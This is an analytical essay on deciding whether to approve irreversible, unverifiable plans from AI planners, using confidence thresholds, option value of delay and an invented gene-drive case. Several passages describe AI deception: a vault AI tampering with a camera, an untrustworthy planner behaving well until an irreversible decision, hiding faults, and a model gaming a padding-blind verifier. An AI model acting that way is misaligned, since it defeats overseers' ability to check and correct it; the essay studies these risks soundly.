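# Irreversibility and the option value of delay when adopting AI-generated plans

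## What is being decided when someone approves a plan they cannot check?

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo it within the time that matters without unacceptable expense or harm. Flooding a valley for a reservoir and removing a kidney are examples. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have written about such decisions for decades, mostly in relation to investment and the environment. A recurring idea in their work is that people who have not yet taken an irreversible step still have a choice, and that keeping it can be valuable. AI systems raise the same problem in a new form, because they may propose an irreversible plan with a large promised benefit that is too complex for the people in charge to check. Those people must decide how sure to be before approving the plan, and whether to wait for better ways of checking it, given that waiting also has drawbacks.

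In this section, the *planner* is the AI system that produces a plan, and the *approver* is the person or body that decides whether anyone carries it out, such as an engineer, a hospital board or a health ministry. Eric Drexler's *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* describes a similar division of labour, in which AI models generate many candidate plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps. He cautions that these are roles, and that very capable models could fill any or all of them. An approver with the final say can stop a plan but does not necessarily understand it.

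An *unverifiable plan* is one whose consequences the approver cannot check well enough to judge the plan on its content, even if they have the complete plan in front of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, uses the example of an air conditioner in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Someone from the thirteenth century who was shown the correct design could not tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics they don't know.

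### The particle accelerator

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the approver's difficulty in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2018). Suppose an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works. If they reject it because they do not understand it, Christiano said, they permanently shut themselves out of a large range of things the AI could do for them.

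Refusing one plan for an accelerator means going without one accelerator, but a rule of refusing every plan people cannot follow would exclude every benefit that depends on reasoning beyond human reach. Such benefits may be the main reason for having a powerful planner. Approving a plan to see whether it works is a reasonable policy when failure means dismantling an expensive machine, but a poor one when the first failure is permanent.

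Christiano raised the example while discussing how to train AI systems. A trainer can reward a decision because it turned out well, or because people understand why it is a good decision, and he had serious safety concerns about rewarding results alone. He discussed debate as a remedy, in which a second AI attacks the proposal, the first one answers, and a human judge follows the dispute one point at a time without having to understand the whole. He regarded it as an open question whether such debates favour the accurate answer or merely the one that is easier to defend. If debate did work, the accelerator design would become verifiable without any change to the plan or the approver, so whether a plan is verifiable depends partly on the tools available for checking it.

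### Relying on the planner

An approver who cannot judge a plan's content has to rely on something else, such as the planner's past record, the care its developers took in building and testing it, or the opinion of other experts. This is *deference*, which means acting on an AI system's judgement without being able to check it. Deference can be reasonable, and airline passengers do something similar whenever they board. But independent engineers can examine the aircraft for the passengers, while nobody may be able to check an unverifiable plan for the approver.

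*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and picks a sequence whose predicted picture people rate highly. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, but another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce an equally good picture. People judge only a forecast of how things will look afterwards, not the plan itself, and the forecast comes from the system they are supposed to be checking.

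The obvious next step is to ask the system whether the diamond is really there. Christiano and his co-authors imagine training it to answer such questions, using simple cases in which people already know the truth. A system that reports what it has worked out about the diamond would score the same in that training as one that reports what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers would differ only when the plans become too intricate for people to follow, and Christiano and his co-authors could not say which of the two systems the training would produce.

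Any track record can have the same gap, because it comes from plans that people could check, at least afterwards, and the approver wants to apply it to a plan that nobody can check. The record is still evidence, often the best available. Its weight depends on whether the planner produces good plans in general or only plans that look good to its examiners. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), an essay on institutions that delegate judgement to AI, adds the practical worry that a system can be right often enough to become indispensable while nobody can examine its reasoning.

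An explanation from the planner helps only sometimes, on the evidence Lumbroso (2026) brings together in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found much the same with language models, but people could again tell right answers from wrong ones when they could look up a source or notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso therefore grades reasons by what an outsider can do with them. A reason is legible if the outsider can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if the outsider can compare it with what the system actually does.

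His own experience shows that one project can involve more than one grade. He had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he did not need to read. He could test whether the app did each thing he wanted, so he could verify the reasons that concerned its purpose. He could read and dispute the reasons for the technical choices, but only someone else could verify them. This is a single, self-reported case, which he offers as an illustration. He could also try the app and correct it, whereas people may not learn whether an irreversible plan serves its purpose until it is too late to stop.

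In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell by inspecting a highly capable AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output passes through a vast and partly unknown world before those consequences appear. He says that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain. If he is right, the most valuable plans will usually be ones that approvers cannot verify.

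The argument sets a high standard for checking, though. Nobody foresees all the effects of a human plan either, and approvers manage by checking enough of them. Some things are also much easier to check than to find, such as the key that opens a lock. It is unclear how many real-world plans share that property, and Yudkowsky replies that partial checks give little assurance anyway if the planner is as clever as the approver and is trying to deceive them.

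Drexler is more willing to reject plans. "Poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection," he writes, and in the arrangement he has in mind, rejecting one loses little because the models produce many plans and people discard most of them anyway. But when no plan that reaches the goal can be explained, as in Christiano's accelerator example, following this rule means giving up the goal.

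### Degrees of irreversibility

In one sense every event is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, a legal paper, points out that time runs one way, so any loss is final. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, considers the same point as an objection to the concept of irreversibility. A definition that includes cost and time avoids this problem, because people can often restore what they cared about even though they can't return to the past, and it makes sense to ask how much that would cost and how long it would take.

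Scientists often leave those terms undefined. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened 996 articles and found 91 that made substantive use of the idea, about three quarters of which gave no definition. They distinguish a relative sense, in which a change is irreversible on a timescale that concerns people, from a categorical sense, in which it cannot be reversed at all. Whether a change is irreversible in the relative sense can depend on the timescale chosen. Two influential studies of climate tipping points separate a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. An ice sheet that took 3,000 years to grow back would be irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on an ethical horizon of 10,000 years. It is also not always clear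 which changes are categorically irreversible. Buhr and her colleagues include both extinction and heavy water pollution, although people have restored some badly polluted lakes at great expense.

Someone approving a plan usually needs to distinguish only three degrees of reversibility. They may be able to restore the earlier state exactly, repair the damage with money or effort, or do neither. These degrees don't measure how bad the harm is.

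| Degree | A small harm | A large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly undoable | A wrong setting in one user's account, with the old value on file | A billion dollars sent to the wrong account, at a bank that can still cancel the transfer |
| Repairable at a cost | A scratched car | A polluted river that takes thirty years to clean |
| Final | The loss of the only copy of a family photograph | The extinction of a species |

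The middle row covers a wide range of cases, and its lower boundary is hard to locate. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when the available remedy is not enough. He adds that outsiders may never be able to know whether a remedy is enough. Compensation for a ruined fishing ground might satisfy a ministry but leave the fishing village no better off. Whether a loss is irreparable also depends on who has to repair it, since a rich state can pay for a clean-up that a village cannot.

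Approvers can avoid two mistakes by judging how irreversible a loss is separately from how large it is. If they treat every large risk as irreversible, they will reject plans that people could have corrected along the way. They will also accept small permanent losses, which can add up, if they look only at size.

Benefits can be irreversible too. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and people born since then have benefited without anyone having to eradicate it again. By contrast, a mosquito-spraying programme protects people only while somebody keeps paying for it. A later government can stop the programme if it turns out to do harm, but can just as easily let it lapse when it is doing good. Permanence therefore increases the value of a good plan as well as the danger of a bad one.

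### Act now, try part of it, wait or refuse

Someone asked to approve an irreversible plan can carry out all of it now, try part of it and see what happens, wait and keep the plan available, or refuse and drop it.

A plan can be tested in part only if one of its parts works alone and stays small. Half a bridge carries no traffic, so building it reveals little about the finished bridge. If the plan releases something that spreads by itself, a trial in one valley may become the full release after a short delay.

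Waiting and refusing look the same on the day of the decision, since nothing happens in either case, but an approver who waits keeps the means to carry out the plan and has some idea of what would reopen the question, such as a date or a test result. Without that idea, waiting amounts to refusing. An approver can also end up refusing unintentionally if the opportunity passes while they wait. The *option value of delay* is what the approver gains from keeping the choice open, compared with having to decide now or never.

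### The mosquito release

The following case and its numbers are invented, and later sections return to it. A health ministry asks a planner how to reduce malaria. The planner proposes releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a self-spreading genetic change, that suppresses the species carrying the disease. An ordinary gene variant on one of a parent's paired chromosomes passes to about half of the offspring, but a gene drive passes to more than half, so it can spread through a wild population from a small release.

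The ministry's staff can check the budget, the release sites and how the change behaves in caged insects. But the plan's success depends on the planner's predictions about wild mosquitoes, and the animals that eat or compete with them, over the coming decades. The staff cannot check those predictions, and nobody can reverse the release once the insects are breeding in the wild.

Releasing the mosquitoes is worth +100 if the plan is good and −300 if it is bad. Refusing is worth 0. The units are arbitrary, but it matters that a bad release does three times as much harm as a good one does good. The zero stands for the world without the release, where people will go on dying of malaria, and their deaths are as irreversible as any harm the mosquitoes might cause.

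The example leaves out the many ways a real release could end between the two extremes. By using a single scale, it also assumes that enough lives saved could outweigh whatever is lost, which not everyone accepts. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* describes a view from environmental ethics that some losses, especially extinctions, differ in kind from the goods they would be weighed against. Someone who holds that view may object to the −300 because it puts the loss on the same scale as lives saved.

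The ministry estimates an 80 percent chance that the plan is good. Its staff could not get this estimate from the plan itself, so they based it on the planner's record on earlier plans and the views of outside biologists. If the planner does well only where people can check its work, 80 percent is too high. Even if the estimate is sound, the ministry still has to compare it with its *confidence threshold*, the lowest chance of the plan being good that makes approving it now the best choice.

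## How much confidence should an irreversible plan require?

Suppose the ministry must decide today and will never get another chance. It can release the mosquitoes or refuse for good. Let p be the chance that the plan is good, G the gain if it is good, and L the loss if it is bad. On average a release is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L, and a refusal is worth 0. The two are equal when p reaches the confidence threshold:

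p* = L / (L + G)

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, the threshold is 300/400, or 75 percent. The ministry's estimate of 80 percent is above it, and a release is worth +20 on average. At 70 percent it would be worth −20. If the ministry could wait for a better check, the threshold would be higher, because releasing today would also give up the chance to use that check.

Doctors have a version of this rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a paper about rural Burkina Faso, traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. This is the same formula rearranged. B and H are both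 measured against giving no treatment, just as the ministry measures its gain and loss against refusing.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh the harms of a treatment more heavily than the harms of the disease. If the ministry gave double weight to harm that it caused, the loss would become 600 and the threshold about 86 percent, so it would refuse. Whether to add that weight is an ethical question that better predictions about mosquitoes would not answer. The medical model also gives wrong answers if a doctor counts the same outcome in both the probabilities and the values. The ministry would make a similar mistake if it lowered its 80 percent because a bad release would be so terrible, since the −300 already accounts for how bad it would be.

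*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to the release of AI models. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want odds of at least 100 to 1 that the model is safe, or a probability of about 99 percent.

### When people can repair the harm

So far we have assumed that a bad release can't be undone. Suppose instead that the ministry would notice a bad release 90 percent of the time and could then undo 90 percent of the damage. The damage would be 30 if the ministry noticed and 300 if it did not, or 57 on average. The threshold falls to 57/157, about 36 percent, so the ministry could reasonably approve a plan more likely to be bad than good.

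More than half of that 57 comes from the one case in ten where nobody notices the fault. This is a problem for unverifiable plans, because people who cannot tell beforehand what a plan will do may also be slow to see that it has gone wrong. If the ministry noticed only half of all bad releases, the average loss would be 165 and the threshold about 62 percent. The calculation also ignores the cost of the repair and the risk of undoing a good release by mistake, and it assumes that large damage is as easy to repair as small damage, which is often untrue.

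An approver can sometimes proceed with less confidence by making a smaller decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a company whose managers decide whether to keep paying for safety controls and evidence, and leave the decision to deploy a product to a later review. They need enough confidence to justify the spending, but not yet enough to justify deployment.

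### From trust in the planner to confidence in the plan

The ministry's confidence in the plan rests mostly on its confidence in the planner. Let a be the chance that the planner is trustworthy, s the chance that its plan is good if it is, and b the chance that its plan is good if it is not. Then:

p = a × s + (1 − a) × b

If s is 95 percent and b is 20 percent, the ministry needs a to be about 73 percent to reach a threshold of 75 percent. Its own estimate of 80 percent corresponds to an 80 percent chance that the planner is trustworthy. But the ministry could not reach a threshold of 99 percent even if it were certain that the planner was trustworthy, because a trustworthy planner still makes mistakes and produces a good plan only 95 percent of the time. To approve a plan that requires 99 percent confidence, the ministry would need a more capable planner, an independent check or a way to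 limit the damage.

The table applies these figures to plans with a gain of 100. "Repairable" means people notice 90 percent of faults and then undo 90 percent of the damage.

| Loss if the plan is bad | Threshold if final | Trust needed | Threshold if repairable | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 16% | None |
| 300 | 75% | 73% | 36% | 22% |
| 900 | 90% | 93% | 63% | 57% |
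| 9,900 | 99% | Impossible | 95% | Almost 100% |

The low figures on the right are probably too generous. They assume that people would notice a fault just as often whoever designed the plan, but an untrustworthy planner might hide the faults in its plans. It might also do more damage than an honest mistake would. At 80 percent trust, the release's value of +20 is the sum of +64 from the chance that the planner is trustworthy and −44 from the chance that it isn't. If a bad plan from an untrustworthy planner caused a loss of 425 instead of 300, the total would be zero. The ministry should therefore ask how much damage an untrustworthy planner could do, as well as how likely the planner is to be untrustworthy.

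Adopting an irreversible plan does not require trusting the planner with everything. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that to be willing to hand over every decision, a person must defer completely to the AI's expectations, and the AI's values must match theirs almost perfectly. For a particular kind of decision, the AI's better knowledge can make up for somewhat different values.

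Leaving a choice to someone better informed can give a worse result if that person has different interests. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding for her whether to open it, but his payoff from opening it is equally likely to be hers plus 4 or hers minus 3. Alice averages 2 if she always opens the box and about 1.9 if she leaves the choice to Bob.

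### What evidence could justify high confidence?

A fairly short record of past plans can support a threshold of 75 percent. If the planner's earlier plans are a fair sample of plans like this one, 11 successes and no failures show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than 25 percent of the time. Higher thresholds need much longer records. The *rule of three* puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence, after n trials without a failure. A threshold of 99 percent therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. A planner that failed 1 percent of the time would have slightly less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300.

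Kaur calculates that it takes 299 trials without a failure to support a 1 percent bound on the failure rate, 2,995 for a 0.1 percent bound, and almost 300,000 for a 0.001 percent bound. With one failure, a health ministry would need about 470 trials to support the 1 percent bound. Few ministries have seen 300 finished plans for controlling a disease, let alone 3,000.

Trials also count for less when they resemble one another, as when a planner succeeds with the same spraying programme in 25 districts. By the standard approximation that Kaur uses, if a record consists of groups of 25 similar tasks, even a correlation of 0.1 within each group makes 300 trials worth only about 88 independent ones.

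The trials must also represent the plan the ministry is considering. Kaur points out that a clean test record is evidence about real use only if we assume some connection between the two. A system could pass every test and still fail in nearly every real case if testers almost never tried the kind of case where it fails. She also compares two public sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that a test can differ a good deal from ordinary use, though not how well the prompts match the real attacks they are meant to imitate.

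Success on reversible tasks may not carry over to irreversible ones. People correct a reversible plan as they go, so they deserve some of the credit for its success. Reversible plans also tend to show results quickly, whereas a gene drive against mosquitoes could look successful for ten years before the animals that eat them began to decline. And if an untrustworthy planner can tell which decisions people will be unable to undo, it has a reason to behave well until it gets one. Its record on reversible tasks would then look the same as a trustworthy planner's, so more successes on those tasks would not raise *a*.

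A better test is one that trustworthy and untrustworthy planners would answer differently. Suppose a test exposes 90 percent of untrustworthy planners and wrongly accuses 10 percent of trustworthy ones. If the ministry starts with a at 50 percent and the planner passes, a rises to 90 percent. By Kaur's calculation, one such test provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand. The two percentages are hard to know, however. Testers can measure how often the test exposes untrustworthy planners only by trying it on a system they know to be untrustworthy, and a planner that recognises the test may pass it anyway. Herrmann and colleagues add that, as the stakes rise, people can rely less on trial and error to learn when to delegate.

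### The best-looking plan is probably overrated

If the planner compared many plans before recommending one, the ministry should expect the recommended plan to be worse than it looks, even if the planner's estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that some estimates are too high and others too low by chance, so the plan with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated.

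*The Optimizer's Curse* illustrates the problem with three options whose true values are all zero. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who chooses that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when some options are truly better than others, but not by as much as the paper first reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, even though people would pick the best of those options 73 percent of the time.

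Suppose the true values of 100 candidate plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their estimates independently follow the same distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate averages about 3.5. Half the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between the plans and half from error, so the true value of the plan with the highest estimate averages only about 1.8.

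A plan worth 1.8 is still much better than a typical one, and when every estimate is equally reliable, the plan with the highest estimate is the best choice. But an approver comparing the plan with a threshold also needs to know how good it is. Suppose a plan is good enough only if its true value is above 2, and the top plan's estimate is 3.5. An approver who took that estimate at face value would put the chance that the plan is good enough at 93 percent. Allowing for how the plans vary lowers that chance to about 36 percent.

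When some estimates are less reliable than others, the plan with the highest estimate may not be the best one. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the paper, imagines ten boxes of coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by as much as 20, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who goes by the labels alone will choose the box marked 60 and get 45 coins instead of 50. Plans that are hard to check are like the nine unreliable boxes, so choosing the highest-scoring plan will tend to favour them.

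Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value that seemed likely before the analysis, and moving less reliable estimates further. To do this properly, people need to know how much the true values vary and how large the errors are, and for an unverifiable plan they may have to guess both.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on questions not used to select it, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256 questions. The results suggest that a more thorough check makes the winner's score more accurate, though the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other plans because the study used mostly small models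 on tasks with known answers.

A planner can also choose plans with a *verifier*, which is any tool or procedure that passes or fails a plan, sometimes by scoring it. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the improvement from picking the best of many candidates with an imperfect verifier equals the improvement from a perfect one times the correlation between the imperfect verifier's scores and the truth. In the example of 100 plans, that correlation is about 0.71, so the improvement is again 1.8.

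This arithmetic works only for random errors. Some verifiers make the same mistake every time, and a planner can learn to exploit it. One verifier in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) scored written explanations but could not detect padding, so it gave higher scores to explanations that cited everything than to ones that cited only what mattered. When a model trained against it, the model's scores became nearly perfect while the true quality of its explanations lagged behind. Lowering all the scores by the same proportion would not have helped, because the explanations would have stayed in the same order.

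### Why errors average out in low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano describes a setting where approvers would not need such high confidence. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

In that setting he argues for a limit on regret, which is how much worse the system does in total than one that always acts as people would want. The limit is proportional to ρ × k × √T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1 and k is 10, the formula gives 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and 0.01 per decision over a million.

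The average falls because the system learns from each mistake before it has made many more, and no single mistake does much harm. Neither is true of the mosquito release. With only one decision, the limit is at least as large as the worst harm that decision can do, so it doesn't rule out even the worst outcome. The ministry might learn a lot from a bad release, but it could not use the lesson on the same valley.

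The limit also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. Developers must be able to score decisions correctly, and the proof covers only simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but his argument is informal.

He also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to serious harm. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Even there, if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, things can get steadily worse through steps too small to alarm anyone. A rule applied to each decision separately would allow every step.

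Risk can add up across repeated irreversible decisions. An approver who is 99 percent confident in each of 70 unrelated plans has about an even chance of approving at least one bad one. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that low error rates on individual actions can still leave a high risk of permanent loss across a whole system. It recommends preventing any decision-maker from releasing irreversible power alone, instead of trying to prove that an AI system is always right.

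### Does an extreme loss forbid everything?

The threshold rises towards 100 percent as the possible loss grows. If the loss is a million times the gain, the approver needs to be about 99.9999 percent sure, and if the loss is infinite, the approver needs to be certain. But people should almost never be certain of anything except truths of logic. Since almost any plan could conceivably lead to a disaster, the rule seems to forbid almost every plan.

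One reply is that L is the average loss across all the ways a plan can be bad, not the worst imaginable loss. Suppose a bad release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000 and otherwise causes a loss of 300. The average loss is then about 301, and the threshold hardly changes. This reply works only if the approver has reason to believe that the extreme case is so unlikely. If its chance were one in a thousand, the average loss would be about 1,300 and the threshold about 93 percent, and the ministry would have to refuse. A track record cannot distinguish between such small chances without an enormous number of trials, so the approver needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the mosquitoes could and could not cause the disaster.

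Refusing can also lead to extreme losses. If the release could prevent an epidemic as bad as the worst harm it might cause, G is very large too, and the threshold need not be high. If both choices carried some chance of an infinite loss, the rule would forbid both, and the ministry would have to compare how likely each loss was. Some precautionary rules give priority to avoiding the worst outcome, but applying them also requires considering the worst outcome of refusing.

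Doctors often make decisions where both treating and not treating can cause harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. Before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, they want to be almost certain that it is cancer, because the treatment is so toxic. Patients may die in either case, but doctors require very different levels of confidence because they compare the harm of treating with the harm of not treating.

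## What is waiting worth if a better check may come?

The 75 percent threshold assumes that the ministry must decide today. If it can wait a year and expects to know more by then, it should also count the value of what it might learn. Economists first worked out how to do this for decisions about wild land.

### Learning before an irreversible step

Suppose a landowner can clear a forest now or leave it standing. Clearing is permanent, but an owner who leaves the forest standing can decide again later, perhaps knowing more about its value. In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the owner replaces each uncertain future value with its average and picks the choice with the higher total. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that this method is biased towards clearing, because clearing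 also gives up the chance to act on anything the owner learns later. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher conceded that the conventional method may seem irrational, but said that generations of analysts, including him, had used it.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for such a forest. If the owner waits and then keeps the forest, it is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genes, and 60 if it doesn't. If the owner waits and then clears it, the total is 140 either way. An owner who learns which kind of forest it is will keep a valuable one and clear a poor one, which averages 230 at even odds. An owner who waits but learns nothing does best to keep the forest, which averages 190. The information is therefore worth 40. Arrow and Fisher called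 this the *quasi-option value*, which is the value of the information expected to arrive, given that nobody has yet taken the irreversible step.

Free information can't lower the average result, because the owner can always ignore it. If A and B are the uncertain values of two choices, and E stands for the average, then:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

The left side describes an owner who learns both values before choosing, and the right side describes one who has to choose first. Both sides are plain averages, so the result holds even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

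Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated the quasi-option value for a partly real case. Researchers had found a wild relative of maize in a remote mountain range in Mexico that grows back every year without replanting, and breeders hoped to use it to make maize cheaper to grow. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit, with a best case of $6.8 billion. On average, the future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.8 billion from preserving it. But the quasi-option value was $328 million, so developing immediately made sense only if it brought at least that much more in the present than preservation did. An analyst who ignored learning would have developed the land for any immediate advantage.

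Michael Hanemann explained in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that this number is the value of information to someone who has waited, which can differ from its value in the whole decision. If an owner ought to clear the forest today, news that arrives next year is worth nothing to them, though it would have been worth something if they had waited. Hanemann also found that some of his conclusions need changing when the owner can clear any fraction of the land instead of all or none of it.

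### The widget factory

*Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, brought the same idea to a wide audience. In their best-known example, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

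If the firm builds now, it earns 200 immediately and an average of 200 a year from then on. Those earnings are worth 2,200 today, so the firm makes 600 after paying for the factory. If it had to decide now or never, it should build.

But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises. This is worth about 773, compared with 600 for building today, even though the firm misses a year of sales. Half the time the price falls, and a factory built today would lose 400, so waiting saves the firm 200 on average. The other half of the time the price rises, and the firm gives up 200 in sales but gains about 145 by paying for the factory a year later, for a net cost of about 55, or 27 on average. Subtracting 27 from 200 gives 173, the difference between waiting and building today.

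### Waiting a year for a verifier

Suppose biologists expect to finish a verifier for gene-drive plans within a year, and it will pass 90 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones. To account for malaria deaths and other losses during the delay, we can multiply the value of everything the ministry gets after the wait by 0.9. This 10 percent reduction is an invented figure, and it could be far too small for a disease that kills many people every year.

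The ministry is 80 percent confident in the plan. The plan therefore has a 72 percent chance of being good and passing, and a 4 percent chance of being bad and passing. If the ministry releases the mosquitoes only after a pass, waiting is worth:

0.9 × (0.72 × 100 − 0.04 × 300) = 0.9 × 60 = 54

Releasing them now is worth only 20. The ministry would be about 95 percent confident in the plan after a pass and about 33 percent confident after a fail. It would then face a now-or-never decision with a confidence threshold of 75 percent, so it should follow the verifier's result either way.

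A perfect verifier would pass every good plan and no bad one, so waiting for it would be worth 0.9 × 80, or 72. With a useless verifier, the ministry would have the same plan and the same confidence a year later, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 20, or 18.

The verifier doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth a year's delay. If it still passed 90 percent of good plans, the ministry should wait for it unless it also passed more than about 83 percent of bad ones. With the original verifier, releasing now would be better only if a year's delay destroyed more than two thirds of the value. Waiting does so well because the ministry's confidence is only just above 75 percent, which means that releasing the mosquitoes now is worth little on average and the ministry loses little by putting it off.

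### The confidence threshold rises

A more confident ministry has more to lose by waiting. If p is the chance that the plan is good, releasing the mosquitoes now is worth 400p − 300. Waiting for the imperfect verifier, and following its result, is worth:

0.9 × (90p − 60 × (1 − p)) = 135p − 54

The two are equal when p is 246/265, or about 93 percent. With the perfect verifier, waiting is worth 90p and the threshold is 300/310, or about 97 percent.

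Under the earlier assumptions about trust, the ministry must be about 97 percent sure that the planner is trustworthy to meet a 93 percent threshold, compared with about 73 percent sure to meet a 75 percent threshold. If a perfect verifier were a year away, no amount of trust would justify an immediate release, because this planner's plans are good at most 95 percent of the time, which would be below the threshold.

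A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the ministry were 96 percent confident, a fail from the imperfect verifier would lower its confidence to exactly 75 percent. Above 96 percent, it should release the mosquitoes whether the plan passes or fails, so the test is worthless. The test is also worthless below 40 percent, because even a pass would leave the ministry short of 75 percent.

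Between 93 and 96 percent, a fail would still change the ministry's decision. The ministry should use a verifier if one is available today, but it shouldn't wait a year for one.

### Two option values

Economists use two measures of what the ministry gains by being able to wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how they are related.

The quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. For the ministry it is 54 − 18, or 36.

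The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the best the ministry can do if it is allowed to wait, 54, minus the best it can do if it must decide now or never, 20. The difference, 34, is the option value of delay as defined at the start.

The difference of 2 is what the ministry would lose by releasing the mosquitoes a year late without learning anything. The gap is larger for the widget factory. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives a quasi-option value of 227 and a Dixit-Pindyck value of 173. The two differ because building a year later without watching the price would reduce the firm's profit from 600 to 545.

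The table gives both measures for the imperfect verifier at different levels of confidence.

| Chance the plan is good | Release now | Wait, learn nothing | Wait for the verifier | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 70% | −20 | 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 54 | 36 | 34 |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 67.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
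| 95% | 80 | 72 | 74.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 97% | 88 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 0 | 0 |

At 50 and 70 percent, the quasi-option value equals the Dixit-Pindyck value because the ministry would refuse the plan without the verifier, so waiting doesn't postpone any benefit. At 95 percent, the quasi-option value is still positive even though the ministry should release the mosquitoes now, so a positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough, because it already subtracts the benefits lost by waiting.

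To reach a decision with the quasi-option value, Traeger adds what he calls the simple option value, which is what the ministry gains from being able to carry out the plan later even if it learns nothing. The quasi-option value is 36 and the simple option value is 18, so waiting is worth 54. The ministry should wait because 54 is more than 20.

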